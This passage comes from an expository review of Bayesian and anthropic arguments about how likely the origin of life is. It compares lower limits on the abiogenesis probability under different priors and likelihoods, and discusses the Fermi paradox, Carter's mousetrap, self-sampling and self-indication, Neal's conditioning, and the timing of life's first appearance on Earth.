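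| 4 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 7 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The cutoff is 10⁻¹⁵ in the first three rows and 10⁻³⁰ in the last. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ for the observable universe, even the smallest allowed value of p would give an expected four million inhabited planets, so the observation could not rule out any allowed value.

The limit in the uniform column is 5% of the planets (11% when there are only ten), and the inverse-square column follows the cutoff. Balbi and Lingam remark that for the agnostic the product of N and the lower limit on p is "around unity", which they describe as the quantitative form of the expectation that the Galaxy has at least one inhabited planet. That is roughly right for the values of N they tried, but the limit creeps upward. For very large N it is close to

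μ = 0.58 × N^0.05

so μ gains one power of ten for every twenty that N gains. The exponent 0.05 is just the 5% of the posterior that lies below the limit. A 99% limit would grow as N^0.01 instead. With a log-uniform prior, raising N uncovers more powers of ten of p above 1/N, all of which fit the observation equally well, and the lowest 5% of the posterior stretches along with the rest. The agnostic's 7 inhabited planets in the observable universe therefore owe nothing to any evidence beyond the first 0.051 or so.

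None of the columns gives the confidence limit of 0.051. That limit is a fair summary of what the observation contributes, because the likelihood is below 5% for any smaller μ and rises to 63% by μ = 1. It is also the only one of these limits that does not change with N. But the probability that μ exceeds some value depends on a prior, and the limits from the three priors differ by 28 powers of ten in the last row.

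### Reworking *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*

Baak and Snoek applied their limit to a prior that Sandberg and colleagues had built to work out how surprising it would be to find nobody else in the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the Drake equation a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. Six of the factors have log-uniform distributions, the widest being the lifetime of a civilisation, from a hundred years to ten billion. For abiogenesis they used a bell curve in the logarithm of the expected number of origins, centred on one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They think this centre is generous, and say they chose it because it makes their own conclusion harder to reach.

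The resulting distribution for the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is very lopsided, with a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. The probability that the expected number is below 1 is 52% for the Galaxy and, in effect, 38% for the observable universe. The paper concludes that an empty sky should not surprise us, so there is no paradox to explain.

Baak and Snoek object that this leaves out the one civilisation we know about. They rebuilt the distribution, discarded every value below 0.051 for the observable universe, and counted the remaining values. The last row of the table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to their rebuilt distribution instead of discarding the low values.

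| Probability that μ is below 1 | Galaxy | Observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | 52% | 38% |
| Rebuilt by Baak and Snoek | 48% | 26% |
| Cut at 0.051 | 32% | 2.4% |
| Weighted by 1 − e^(−μ) | 30% | 0.7% |

A cut at the confidence limit eliminates a theory with μ = 0.04 but leaves one with μ = 0.06 at its full prior weight, although the second makes our existence almost as unlikely. Bayes' rule instead multiplies their prior weights by 0.04 and 0.06. Because the cut keeps every theory with μ between 0.051 and 1 at full weight, it understates the effect of the observation. Baak and Snoek's conclusion that we are probably not alone in the observable universe would be stronger if they had used Bayes' rule.

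Baak and Snoek attribute the gap between 26% and 38% in the second row to the unusually flat tail of the original distribution, but it may come from a difference in units. They list the spread for abiogenesis as 50, and if their program treated that as 50 powers of *e*, the spread was only 22 powers of ten. A rough calculation gives about 25% with a spread of 22 powers of ten and 39% with a spread of 50, close to the two published figures. Applying Bayes' rule to the original distribution gives about 23% for the Galaxy and 0.4% for the observable universe.

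These percentages are small because the prior is so wide. Uncertainty about abiogenesis alone spreads it over a hundred powers of ten or more, so very little of its weight lies near μ = 1. Most of the weight is on values of μ that imply either a universe full of civilisations or one where we should expect none, and conditioning on our existence removes the latter.

### The chance of a second success

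A separate calculation in the same paper asks how probable it is that somebody else exists, given that we do. For a known μ this is the probability of two or more successes divided by the probability of at least one:

P(at least two, given at least one) = [1 − (1 + μ)e^(−μ)] / [1 − e^(−μ)]

When μ is much smaller than 1 the result is close to μ/2. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, derives the same formula for independent origins of life. (Life that starts once and then spreads to other planets still counts as one origin.)

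| Expected number μ | Chance of a second success, given one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.051 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 92.5% |

The first row shows a difficulty with Frank and Sullivan's interpretation of their line. They write that as long as p is larger than about 10⁻²⁴, humanity is not the only technological species that has ever evolved. But just above the line μ is only about 0.01, so a second species is very unlikely. A 95% chance of a second species requires μ = 4.5, or p of about 10⁻²¹, some 450 times above the line. For values of p in between, a second species may or may not have evolved.

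Baak and Snoek emphasise the figure of 42%. They regard μ = 1 as the most straightforward estimate after one event, and a conservative one. It would be the best estimate if somebody had searched every planet and found exactly one civilisation, since the exactly-one likelihood peaks at μ = 1. Nobody has done such a search, so the at-least-one likelihood applies. It keeps rising with μ, so the observation alone does not single out 1 or any other value.

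A Bayesian would average the chance of a second success over the posterior for μ. For the log-uniform prior this is unexpectedly easy. The exactly-one likelihood divided by p is N(1 − p)^(N−1), whose integral from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. The corresponding integral for the at-least-one likelihood is about ln N + 0.577, as before. Dividing gives the probability that the first success is the only one:

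P(only one) = 1 / (ln N + 0.577)

This is 10% for ten thousand planets, 6% for ten million and 2% for the observable universe. Under the uniform prior, the chance of being alone is 1/N, or one in ten million for ten million planets. The inverse-square prior with the 10⁻¹⁵ cutoff gives 95% for the same number of planets. The 42% is roughly in the middle only because Baak and Snoek chose a middle value of μ.

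Baxter warns that the formula assumes independent planets. If some general feature of the world makes life easy everywhere once it is possible anywhere, a second origin need not be much rarer than a first. Averaging over the posterior allows for one version of this. All the planets share the same unknown p, so a success on one raises the probability of success on the others, even though they are independent for any given p. This is why the agnostic with ten million planets gives a second success a 94% probability, while someone certain that μ equalled the agnostic's lower limit of 1.06 would give it only 44%.

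### Where the count should stop

Baak and Snoek could have applied their method to the Galaxy alone. The Galaxy has at least one civilisation, so its expected number would have to exceed 0.051, a limit about 70 billion times higher than theirs. They reject this because the number of civilisations grows with the number of stars, and a limit meant to be the most pessimistic should use all the stars available. They are right, and the same objection applies to counting only the sites on Earth. We look at this Galaxy because we live in it, and any civilisation would find at least one in its own galaxy.

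The observable universe has the same defect. It is the sphere from which light has had time to reach us, so it is centred on us, and its radius is now about 46 billion light-years. Nothing physical happens at its edge. Astronomers in a remote galaxy would have a different sphere, which would contain at least one civilisation as surely as ours does. Life could just as well have started around stars outside our sphere, even though our telescopes cannot see them.

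The time period is a similar choice. Frank and Sullivan count every technological species that has ever arisen, whereas Baak and Snoek apply the 0.051 to civilisations active in the universe's "current state". We are active now, so the present is no more a random draw than the Galaxy is. If a civilisation stays detectable for ten thousand years, an average of 0.051 active at any one moment means about 50,000 over ten billion years. The observation that one technological species has existed at some time supports a limit of only 0.051 for the whole history.

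Suppose the whole universe has K times as many suitable planets as the part we can see. The limit of 0.051 then applies to the whole universe, and the limit for our part is 0.051/K. Totani explains why K may be enormous. According to the theory of cosmic inflation, the early universe went through a burst of exponential expansion. To make the sky as uniform as it is, the burst must have lasted at least about 60 periods, each of which stretched distances by a factor of *e*. If it had stopped at this minimum, the uniform region would be about the size of the observable universe, a coincidence Totani considers unlikely. If it had lasted twice as long, the region would be e⁶⁰ times wider, and its volume about 10⁷⁸ times larger.

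With K = 10⁷⁸, the limit for the observable universe drops to 5 × 10⁻⁸⁰. Totani estimates about 10⁻¹⁷ expected origins in the observable universe, assuming that a strand of 40 nucleotides has to form by chance. This is far above the new limit, but Baak and Snoek's limit decisively excludes it. The same theory predicts some 10⁶¹ origins in the larger universe, so it can account for our existence.

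The probability of being alone also depends on the size of the whole universe. In Baak and Snoek's rebuilt distribution, the probability that μ is below 1 for the observable universe was 26% before the update and 0.7% after it. The updated probability is about 6% if the whole universe is a thousand times larger than the observable part, and 26% again if it is 10⁷⁸ times larger. With the original distribution, the probability in that last case is 37%, almost the 38% that Sandberg and colleagues started with. Their decision to ignore our existence looks like a serious omission if the universe ends at our horizon, but it makes hardly any difference if the universe extends far enough.

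Baak and Snoek might reply that, under their premise, the probability should be evaluated from before life began, when our part of the universe was ordinary and nobody had selected it. But the same argument would equally justify using the Galaxy, which they refused to use, or Earth. Brewer and colleagues arrive at the at-least-one likelihood without that premise, and they define N as the number of suitable sites in the universe, without reference to what we can observe.

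The number of trials could be larger still. Baxter considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, and argues that life might then be certain to exist somewhere even if almost every branch is lifeless. Baxter acknowledges that an infinite space or a collection of universes would have the same effect, and that the argument works only if one treats the existence of life as evidence. Koonin's calculation uses a similar picture, eternal inflation, in which the number of stars is infinite. With infinitely many trials, μ is infinite for any p above zero, so the probability of at least one success is 1 and the at-least-one likelihood becomes the constant likelihood. The existence of life then sets no lower limit on p, whatever the prior.

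## Whether an observer's own existence is evidence

Many astronomers and philosophers think that the likelihood of life on Earth is the same however few planets there are, because nobody could have observed a universe without life. Others regard life on Earth as strong evidence that abiogenesis is common. Both sides accept Bayes' rule and the same formulas, but they disagree about whether observers may treat their own existence as something that could have failed to happen.

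### Carter's mousetrap

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter gave the argument for a constant likelihood its standard form. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) begins with wheat disappearing from a barn. One theory blames mice, and the other blames rats almost exclusively. Somebody sets a trap, and the first animal it catches is a mouse. If the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, too small for a rat, it would have caught a mouse under either theory, so the catch leaves the two theories as plausible as they were.

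Carter treats life on Earth in the same way. The two hypotheses are that life is common on habitable planets and that it is very rare. The first planet we can examine is our own, which was bound to have life because otherwise we would not be here to examine it. The probability of finding life on it is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the prior does not change. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would favour the hypothesis that life is common. Carter credits the biologist Francis Crick with making the same point two years earlier.

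Carter mentions in passing an exception to the mousetrap example. The two likelihoods are equal "unless mice were very rare indeed", since a trap in a barn without mice stays empty. A mouse in the trap shows that the barn had at least one, so with mice as successes, the correct likelihood is the at-least-one likelihood, not the constant one. Carter states no such exception for planets, but the statistician Radford Neal does when summarising the position in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He writes that its supporters do not penalise a theory for making life rare, as long as the theory makes at least one intelligent observer highly probable.

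Carter's definitions also allow the exception. He separates the probabilities that follow from a theory alone from those that also account for how the observation came about, and he gets the second kind by conditioning the first on the selection effect. Applying this rule to the hypotheses themselves changes the prior. Someone whose prior already accounts for the existence of observers has to use the constant likelihood, since any other would count the same fact twice. A prior based only on chemistry, or on ignorance of it, does not yet include that fact. Carter writes that there is no absolute distinction between selection conditions and evidence, and that what matters is to take every relevant fact into account. So "the prior stands" is true of priors that already account for observers. The log-uniform and inverse-square priors do not, because they give most of their weight to values of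 p that would probably leave the Galaxy empty.

### Whitmire's coin and Whitmire's parents

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, accepts that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life but argues that we can still learn something from it. He draws on the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once we know a fact, its probability is 1 under every hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule it can't support any of them. Yet physicists counted an irregularity in Mercury's orbit as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers had known about it for half a century. Glymour's remedy is to use the probability that the fact had before anyone knew it.

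Whitmire illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads three times and is either fair or two-headed, with equal prior probability. Someone who reasons that the three heads have already happened assigns both likelihoods a value of 1 and learns nothing about which coin it is. Before the tosses, however, the probability of three heads was 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin. The posterior probability that the coin is fair is therefore (1/8)/(1/8 + 1) = 1/9.

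The example closest to abiogenesis is Whitmire's own conception. He assumes that a couple has a 0.85 probability of conceiving within a year without contraception and a 0.01 probability with it. If the two cases were equally probable beforehand, his existence raises the probability that his parents used none to 0.85/0.86, or 99%. Whitmire thinks that rejecting this inference because he exists either way would repeat the mistake with the coin. He concludes that we should take the likelihood of life on Earth as it was before life began, and that it was higher if abiogenesis is easy.

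The coin example does not undermine Carter's argument, because the person tossing the coin could have seen tails and still been there to report them. Carter's likelihood of 1 does not depend on how long we have known about life on Earth. The mouse was new evidence, and its likelihood was still 1 because of the trap.

The conception example does involve a selection effect, since people who were never conceived cannot ask about it. Its answer still seems right, partly because couples who use contraception and couples who don't both exist. Among half a million couples of each kind, one year produces about 425,000 children whose parents used no contraception and 5,000 whose parents did. If all these children reasoned like Whitmire and concluded that their parents had not used contraception, 99% would be correct. Abiogenesis, by contrast, is either easy on every planet or hard on every planet.

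A closer analogy is a world in which either every couple uses contraception or none does. If every couple does, there are 10,000 children for every million couples after a year, and all of them reach the wrong conclusion by Whitmire's reasoning. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* restates the example in roughly this form, asking whether conception is easy for humans in general, and gives the same kind of answer. Intuition is a much weaker guide in this version, and the original disagreement remains.

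Whitmire also lists hypotheses that our existence refutes, such as an asteroid that destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, or a pandemic that wiped out humanity a thousand years ago. Carter could agree that our existence refutes both. Under either hypothesis, nobody would be here to observe anything, so its likelihood is zero, like that of p = 0. These examples do not show that our existence favours a theory with many observers over one with few.

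### Where the posterior near 1 comes from

Whitmire's first paper also concludes that life is almost certain to arise on an Earth-like planet while it stays habitable. This depends on a second argument, which compares the time chemistry typically needs to produce life with the time a planet stays habitable, set mainly by its star. Durations that depend on different physics seldom agree even roughly. Whitmire tested this on about 3,000 radioactive half-lives and found that only 1.3% are within a factor of ten of a year, the period of Earth's orbit. Abiogenesis should therefore take either much less time than a planet stays habitable, which he calls easy, or much more, which he calls hard.

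In the 2022 paper he set the prior probability of "easy" close to 1 and that of "hard" to a small number ε. If life on Earth is R times as probable under "easy" as under "hard", the posterior probability of "easy" is

1/(1 + ε/R)

which is close to 1. But it is close to 1 even when R = 1, that is, when the evidence supplies nothing. The table gives the posterior for three priors and three values of R.

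| Prior probability of "easy" | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The first row is Whitmire's case with ε = 0.01. Even if life on Earth had counted tenfold against easy abiogenesis, its posterior would still have been 0.91. The argument about timescales gives no reason for such a prior, since it implies only that one of the two hypotheses holds, not which.

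Whitmire withdrew this step in the 2025 paper. There he uses the two timescales to set the likelihoods, about 1 for "easy" and less than 1/10 for "hard". He gives the hypotheses equal priors, so the preference for "easy" now comes from the evidence. The posterior for "easy" is above 0.91 and the Bayes factor is above 10, which he describes as strong to decisive support on Jeffreys's scale. The minimum of 10 follows from the definition of "hard". If life takes on average ten times as long as a planet has, it arises in time with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095.

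The equal split between the two hypotheses is still a prior. If we instead let p range from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 and keep Whitmire's likelihood, which is p, a log-uniform prior gives a 90% posterior probability that p exceeds 0.1, similar to his figure. An inverse-square prior gives only 7%.

### This planet or some planet

Even if we reason from a time before the event, we still have to choose which event to evaluate. Whitmire evaluates life on Earth, whose probability was p, whereas Baak and Snoek use his argument to evaluate at least one success in the whole observable universe. As with the infected town, the choice matters, because life on this planet is strong evidence for a large p, while life on some planet is hardly any evidence for it if there are billions of planets.

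Bayesians normally prefer the more specific description, since it includes everything in the vaguer one, and "this planet has life" implies that some planet does. The difficulty is that "this planet" is a name we can give only after life has arisen here. Suppose that the planets have numbers, and that a report always names one inhabited planet, chosen at random from the inhabited ones. The report names planet 417. The probability that it names any planet is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and by symmetry each of the N planets is equally likely to be the one named, so the probability of this exact report is

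[1 − (1 − p)^N]/N

The factor 1/N does not depend on p, so we get the at-least-one likelihood even though the report is as specific as possible. The likelihood would be p if someone had chosen number 417 before looking.

Philosophers have had the same dispute about the universe. Several constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow ranges that allow life, and some people take this "fine-tuning" as evidence that there are many universes with different constants, and that ours is one of the few with life. Ian Hacking objected to some arguments of this kind in 1987 and named the mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. A visitor enters a casino, sees somebody roll a double six, and infers that the dice must have been rolling for hours. The probability that *this* roll is a double six is 1/36, however many rolls came before it. The visitor would be right to infer many rolls after learning only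 that a double six had come up at some point, because the probability of at least one double six is 3% after one roll and 94% after a hundred.

White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, extended the objection to universes that exist simultaneously. Other universes may make it more probable that some universe has life, but they do not make it more probable that this one does. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, replies that what matters is how a universe comes to be observed, and that observers can only find themselves in one with life. They are like a visitor whom the casino calls in whenever a double six comes up. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) likewise grants that Hacking found a real fallacy but denies that it occurs in arguments for many universes. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Is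 the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* (2024) notes that their debate has had little contact with physicists' discussion of multiverses.

In cosmology the question is how large N is, and for abiogenesis it is mainly how large p is, so the two descriptions have opposite effects in the two cases. "This one" gives a likelihood of p, which is strong evidence about p and no evidence about N. "Some one" gives 1 − (1 − p)^N, which favours larger N and is only weak evidence about p. Someone who insists on "this universe" to resist the multiverse, and describes the Earth the same way, would have to regard life here as strong evidence that abiogenesis is common.

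### Whether life needs an explanation

In *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007), Roger White notes that researchers almost universally reject the idea that life on Earth began by a fluke, and he thinks they have no good reason to. Knab sets out the argument in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake*, using White's example of pebbles on a beach. The pebbles may lie scattered at random, in order of size towards the water, or in the shape of a smiling stick figure. Each exact arrangement could be equally improbable by chance. We doubt that chance produced the sorted pebbles because waves could have sorted them, and we doubt it for the stick figure because a person might have made it. No alternative makes one particular random scatter more probable than chance does, so the scatter gives us no reason to doubt that chance produced it.

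White puts life in the same category as the scatter. Most scientists do not consider the possibility that somebody made life on purpose, and White sees no reason why blind laws of nature should be "biased toward the marvelous". If an unknown law was no more likely than chance to produce life, the existence of life is not evidence for such a law.

Knab replies that not knowing how a process is biased is different from knowing that it is unbiased. He imagines a coin formed by geological forces, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One head cannot distinguish it from a fair coin, because both have an average probability of heads of 1/2. Two heads have a probability of 1/4 with the fair coin and 1/3 with the geological one, so they are evidence against the fair coin. White could answer that life on Earth is like a single head. But Knab points out that even one head is evidence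 if the alternative is a coin that lands tails three times in four, since the probability of heads is then 1/2 for the fair coin and 1/4 for the alternative.

The chance hypothesis about life is an extreme version of that last coin. Knab cites de Duve's estimate that chance alone would produce life with a probability below one in 10³⁰⁰. Now suppose that we are nearly sure that no law of nature favours life, but we allow one chance in a million that some law makes it practically inevitable. The average likelihood of life under "there may be an unknown law" is then at least 10⁻⁶, almost 300 powers of ten above the chance hypothesis. So White's argument needs much more than the lack of a reason to expect a helpful law. It needs near-certainty that none exists. (The same thing happened to the chemist's prior, where the observation picked out the upper tail.)

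This calculation takes life on this planet as the evidence. If the evidence is instead that life exists on at least one of the roughly 10²² planets in the observable universe, the chance hypothesis still has a likelihood of only about 10⁻²⁷⁸. White's conclusion still holds if there are more than about 10³⁰⁰ planets, as there might be after a long enough period of cosmic inflation, or if Carter is right that the likelihood is constant.

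### Self-sampling and self-indication

Much of the later literature proposes general rules to replace these arguments about particular cases. The two best known are the *self-sampling assumption* and the *self-indication assumption*. Under the first, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you regard yourself as drawn from, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the second, your own existence is also evidence that the number of observers is large. If one theory predicts ten times as many observers as another, this assumption multiplies the first theory's odds relative to the second by ten.

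Neal uses a story to compare the rules. A sailor has a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a coin to decide. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never opened. You are his child, and you know all this except which city the guidebook lists first. How probable is it that you are his only child?

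If you consider only that the sailor has at least one child, the probability of heads is 1/2, because he would have had one however the coin landed. The self-sampling assumption gives the same answer when the reference class contains only the sailor's children. But your mother would have existed whether or not she had a child. She had an even chance of having one if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so for her the probability of heads is 1/3. Self-indication also gives 1/3, since tails leads to twice as many children. Neal thinks that you and your mother, who know the same facts, ought to agree.

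For abiogenesis, self-sampling alone implies that if there are any observers, you are certain to be one of them, on a planet with life. It therefore gives the constant likelihood if the prior already assumes that observers exist, and the at-least-one likelihood if it does not. Self-indication multiplies the prior by the expected number of observers, which is proportional to Np, so for a fixed number of planets the likelihood is proportional to p. Whitmire uses the same likelihood for life on Earth. He mentions self-indication as a possible further argument for his conclusion, but calls it controversial.

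One motive for accepting self-indication is that self-sampling alone leads to the Doomsday Argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴. A randomly chosen human is a thousand times as likely to be the 60 billionth if the total is 10¹¹, so you should be 99.9% sure that humanity will end fairly soon. Self-indication multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand, which exactly cancels the argument. Neal regards the Doomsday Argument as absurd, mainly because its answer depends on whom one counts as human.

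### Neal's full non-indexical conditioning

Neal prefers to use neither assumption. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, is to condition on everything you know, including all your memories, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". The rule leaves out the information that you are that person, because it is indexical, meaning that it depends on who is speaking.

He explains the effect of the details with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally probable at first. Each participant tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody getting this sequence, the likelihood for n participants is 1 − (7/8)^n, which makes 20 participants 7.4 times as probable as one. But you also know your age, your taste in music, your opinion of rice pudding and much else. The chance ε that a given participant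 matches you in all of this is minute, so the probability that at least one does is very nearly proportional to n. Twenty participants are now 20 times as probable as one, which is also what you would conclude from being recruited.

The same change occurs with planets. If a success is any observer at all, the at-least-one likelihood flattens out near p = 1/N. If a success is an observer with exactly your memories, the likelihood is

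1 − (1 − pε)^N ≈ Npε

and ε is so small that the curve never flattens for any p up to 1. Neal estimates that human brains have at least 10^(30 billion) possible sets of memories, while the observable universe could have had at most about 10⁴² observers. He therefore ignores exact duplicates. In an infinite universe this would fail, because somebody with your memories would exist for certain and the likelihood would be constant. Neal suggests setting infinity aside until physicists understand it better.

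Brewer and colleagues apply this likelihood to life, giving log-uniform priors to two unknowns, the probability that life arises at a site and the probability that it then leads to conscious observers. The likelihood is proportional to both, which cancels the priors and leaves uniform posteriors. Alice, who may have spent her whole life in a cell without seeing the sky, can then conclude with 99.9% probability that life arises at more than one in a thousand suitable sites. The 95% lower limit on the probability that life arises at a site is 0.05, whether there are ten planets or ten billion.

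### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom objects to this way of reasoning with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one in which the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and one in which it contains ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication declares that the first is a trillion times more probable and that testing is unnecessary. If an experiment then favours the second theory, the philosopher will attribute the result to error or fraud, since the chance of either is far greater than one in a trillion.

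The same attitude also affects estimates of the number of planets. Suppose that our Galaxy is all there is, that the number N of suitable planets is equally likely to be any power of ten from 10 to 10¹⁰, and that p has the log-uniform prior. With a likelihood proportional to Np, your existence alone makes it 90% probable that N is 10¹⁰, the largest possible value. Astronomers would not accept this inference in place of a survey. The at-least-one likelihood raises the probability of the largest value only from 10% to 18%.

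Neal answers by separating two versions of the story. In the first, the theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it. His example is the astronomer Marochnik's theory that planets like Earth can form only in a narrow region of the Galaxy, which contains between 1% and 10% of its stars. Self-indication lowers the odds of this theory by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a theory that allows such planets everywhere. To test whether this is reasonable, Neal imagines plasma beings who live in the atmosphere of every star, about a dozen to each, whichever theory is true. The beings in our Sun discover that it has a planet with people on it. Such a planet was certain to be possible under the theory that allows them everywhere, but under Marochnik's theory the Sun had to lie in the right region, so the beings also lower the odds of his theory by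 a factor of 10 to 100. Neal asks why we should disagree with them when they know everything we know.

The question is a good one, though Neal concedes that it does not refute self-sampling. If both kinds of being use a reference class that includes them all, they agree, but on a different answer. The star-beings then begin with a strong preference for Marochnik's theory, because a random observer is more likely to be a star-being if there are fewer people on planets. Neal finds that preference as implausible as the Doomsday Argument. The star-beings also reason as observers who would have existed anyway, like the mother in the sailor's child problem, and we know of nobody in that position with respect to life on Earth.

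In the second version, the theories differ in the size of the universe, and companions can't help because the larger universe would have more of them too. Neal replies that we have no sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to the size of the universe, and therefore none for trusting our sense that the philosopher's answer is absurd. This reply is weak because it explains why we might distrust the objection but gives no reason to believe the philosopher.

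Neal has a further reply that applies to our actual situation. If intelligent species were very common, one of them would probably have settled Earth before we evolved or made itself known to us, and we remember no such thing. Let f be the chance that a species elsewhere would interfere in this way, and let V measure the opportunities for such species to arise in time to reach us. The probability that somebody with your memories exists is then proportional to

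p × e^(−fpV)

which has the same form as the exactly-one likelihood and peaks where the expected number of interfering species, fpV, is 1. This removes much of the presumption. Neal takes one factor in p, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, and gives it a prior average of 0.111. Conditioning on your existence raises the average to 0.137 if other species cannot affect us, and leaves it at 0.111 if V = 10. But the limit applies to species that travel or send signals. It allows microbes on billions of planets if intelligence rarely follows, so it does little to restrain the conclusion about abiogenesis.

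### The chance of being the observer selected

Brewer and colleagues also condition on Alice's full set of memories, but they add one more factor and call the result full indexical conditioning. Their data are that Alice exists and that she, of all the observers in the universe, is the one whose data we are analysing. Suppose first that the total number of observers, M, is known.

1. Each observer has the same tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, so she exists with probability εM.
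2. If she exists, the chance that she is the one selected from the M observers is 1/M.
3. The product is ε when M is at least 1. It is zero when M is 0, because then there is nobody to select.

Since M is in fact unknown, they average over its possible values, which gives ε times the probability that M is at least 1. If p is the chance that a site produces conscious observers, and there are N independent sites, the likelihood is

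ε × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The constant ε cancels when we normalise the posterior, leaving the at-least-one likelihood. A larger population gives Alice more chances to exist, but also proportionally more competitors for selection. As before, only values of p well below 1/N lose much support.

Neal had considered something like this rule in 2006 and rejected it. He thought that conditioning on being a particular observer requires supposing that each person has a unique "essence" besides their memories, and he called such essences mystical. Brewer and colleagues, who took their idea from his paper, say that the selection need not be a real event. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories but cannot predict which of the M observers will use it. The professor assigns the observers equal probabilities only out of ignorance, just as we can give each of three closed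 doors a 1/3 probability of hiding a prize without supposing that anyone placed it at random.

A stronger argument for their rule is that it agrees with Neal where his examples are most convincing. Suppose that K observers would exist whatever the value of p, in addition to the M who owe their existence to abiogenesis. The first two steps then give

εM/(M + K)

If K is much larger than M, this is proportional to M, which is Neal's likelihood. The sailor's child lives among billions of people who exist however the coin landed, so the rule favours tails by almost exactly 2 to 1 and gives the mother's answer of 1/3. If the star-beings greatly outnumber the people on planets, the rule also gives Neal's answer about Marochnik's theory. If K is zero, M cancels. As far as anyone knows, K is zero for the origin of life, because every observer we have heard of descends from it.

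So the conclusion that life must be common depends on reasoning from the viewpoint of observers who would have been here anyway. Nobody has shown that such observers exist, and without them the at-least-one likelihood seems the most reasonable of the three. It does not assume that we were bound to exist, as the constant likelihood does when combined with a prior based on chemistry, and it does not treat Earth as a planet picked in advance.

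The table gives the 95% lower limits on p for ten thousand suitable planets, with the log-uniform and inverse-square priors cut off at 10⁻¹⁵. Whitmire considered only two hypotheses, so his row applies his likelihood to the whole range of p. Neal's row leaves out interference from other species.

| Position | Evidence | Likelihood | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior | Inverse-square prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
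| Carter | Life on a planet that was bound to have it | Constant | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Whitmire | Life on Earth, seen from before it began | p | 0.22 | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Self-indication; Neal | An observer like you exists | Proportional to Np | 0.22 | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Self-sampling, with a prior that does not yet assume observers | At least one observer exists | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
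| Baak and Snoek | At least one civilisation exists | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Brewer and colleagues | Alice exists and is the one selected | 1 − (1 − p)^N | 0.05 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

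## What the date of the event adds

Carter's mousetrap could only catch a mouse, but the time it took to go off still gives some evidence of how many mice were in the barn. It will usually go off on the first night if the barn is full of mice, but may take weeks if there is only one. Rocks and genes give a rough but early date for the first life on Earth. So even people who think we were bound to find life on our own planet can ask whether we were bound to find that it began so early.

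### A likelihood for the date

Suppose that a planet becomes suitable for life at time zero, stays suitable for a time T, and produces life at a constant rate λ. The chance that it is still lifeless at time t is e^(−λt), so the probability density for a first origin at t is λe^(−λt). We could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began at some point in the window, which has probability 1 − e^(−λT). Dividing by this gives the likelihood of the date:

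L = λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

When λ is tiny, the numerator is close to λ and the denominator is close to λT, so the likelihood tends to 1/T, not to zero. If life hardly ever begins, it is equally likely to begin at any moment in the window on the few planets where it does. Rates of one origin per trillion years and one per 10¹⁰⁰ years therefore give the same prediction for the date of the origin.

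The likelihood peaks near λ = 1/t, where it is about 1/(et). An early date can therefore favour the best-fitting rate over an arbitrarily slow one by a factor of at most about T/(et). If T is 10 billion years, roughly the Sun's lifetime, and t is 0.5 billion years, this factor is about 7.4.

Fossils show only that life had begun by a certain date. The likelihood that it began by t is (1 − e^(−λt))/(1 − e^(−λT)), which rises from t/T for slow rates to 1 for fast ones. The date can therefore favor a fast rate over a slow one by a factor of at most T/t, or 20 in this example. The table gives both likelihoods relative to their values at very slow rates.

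| Rate λ per billion years | Life began at 0.5 billion years | Life began by 0.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 20 |

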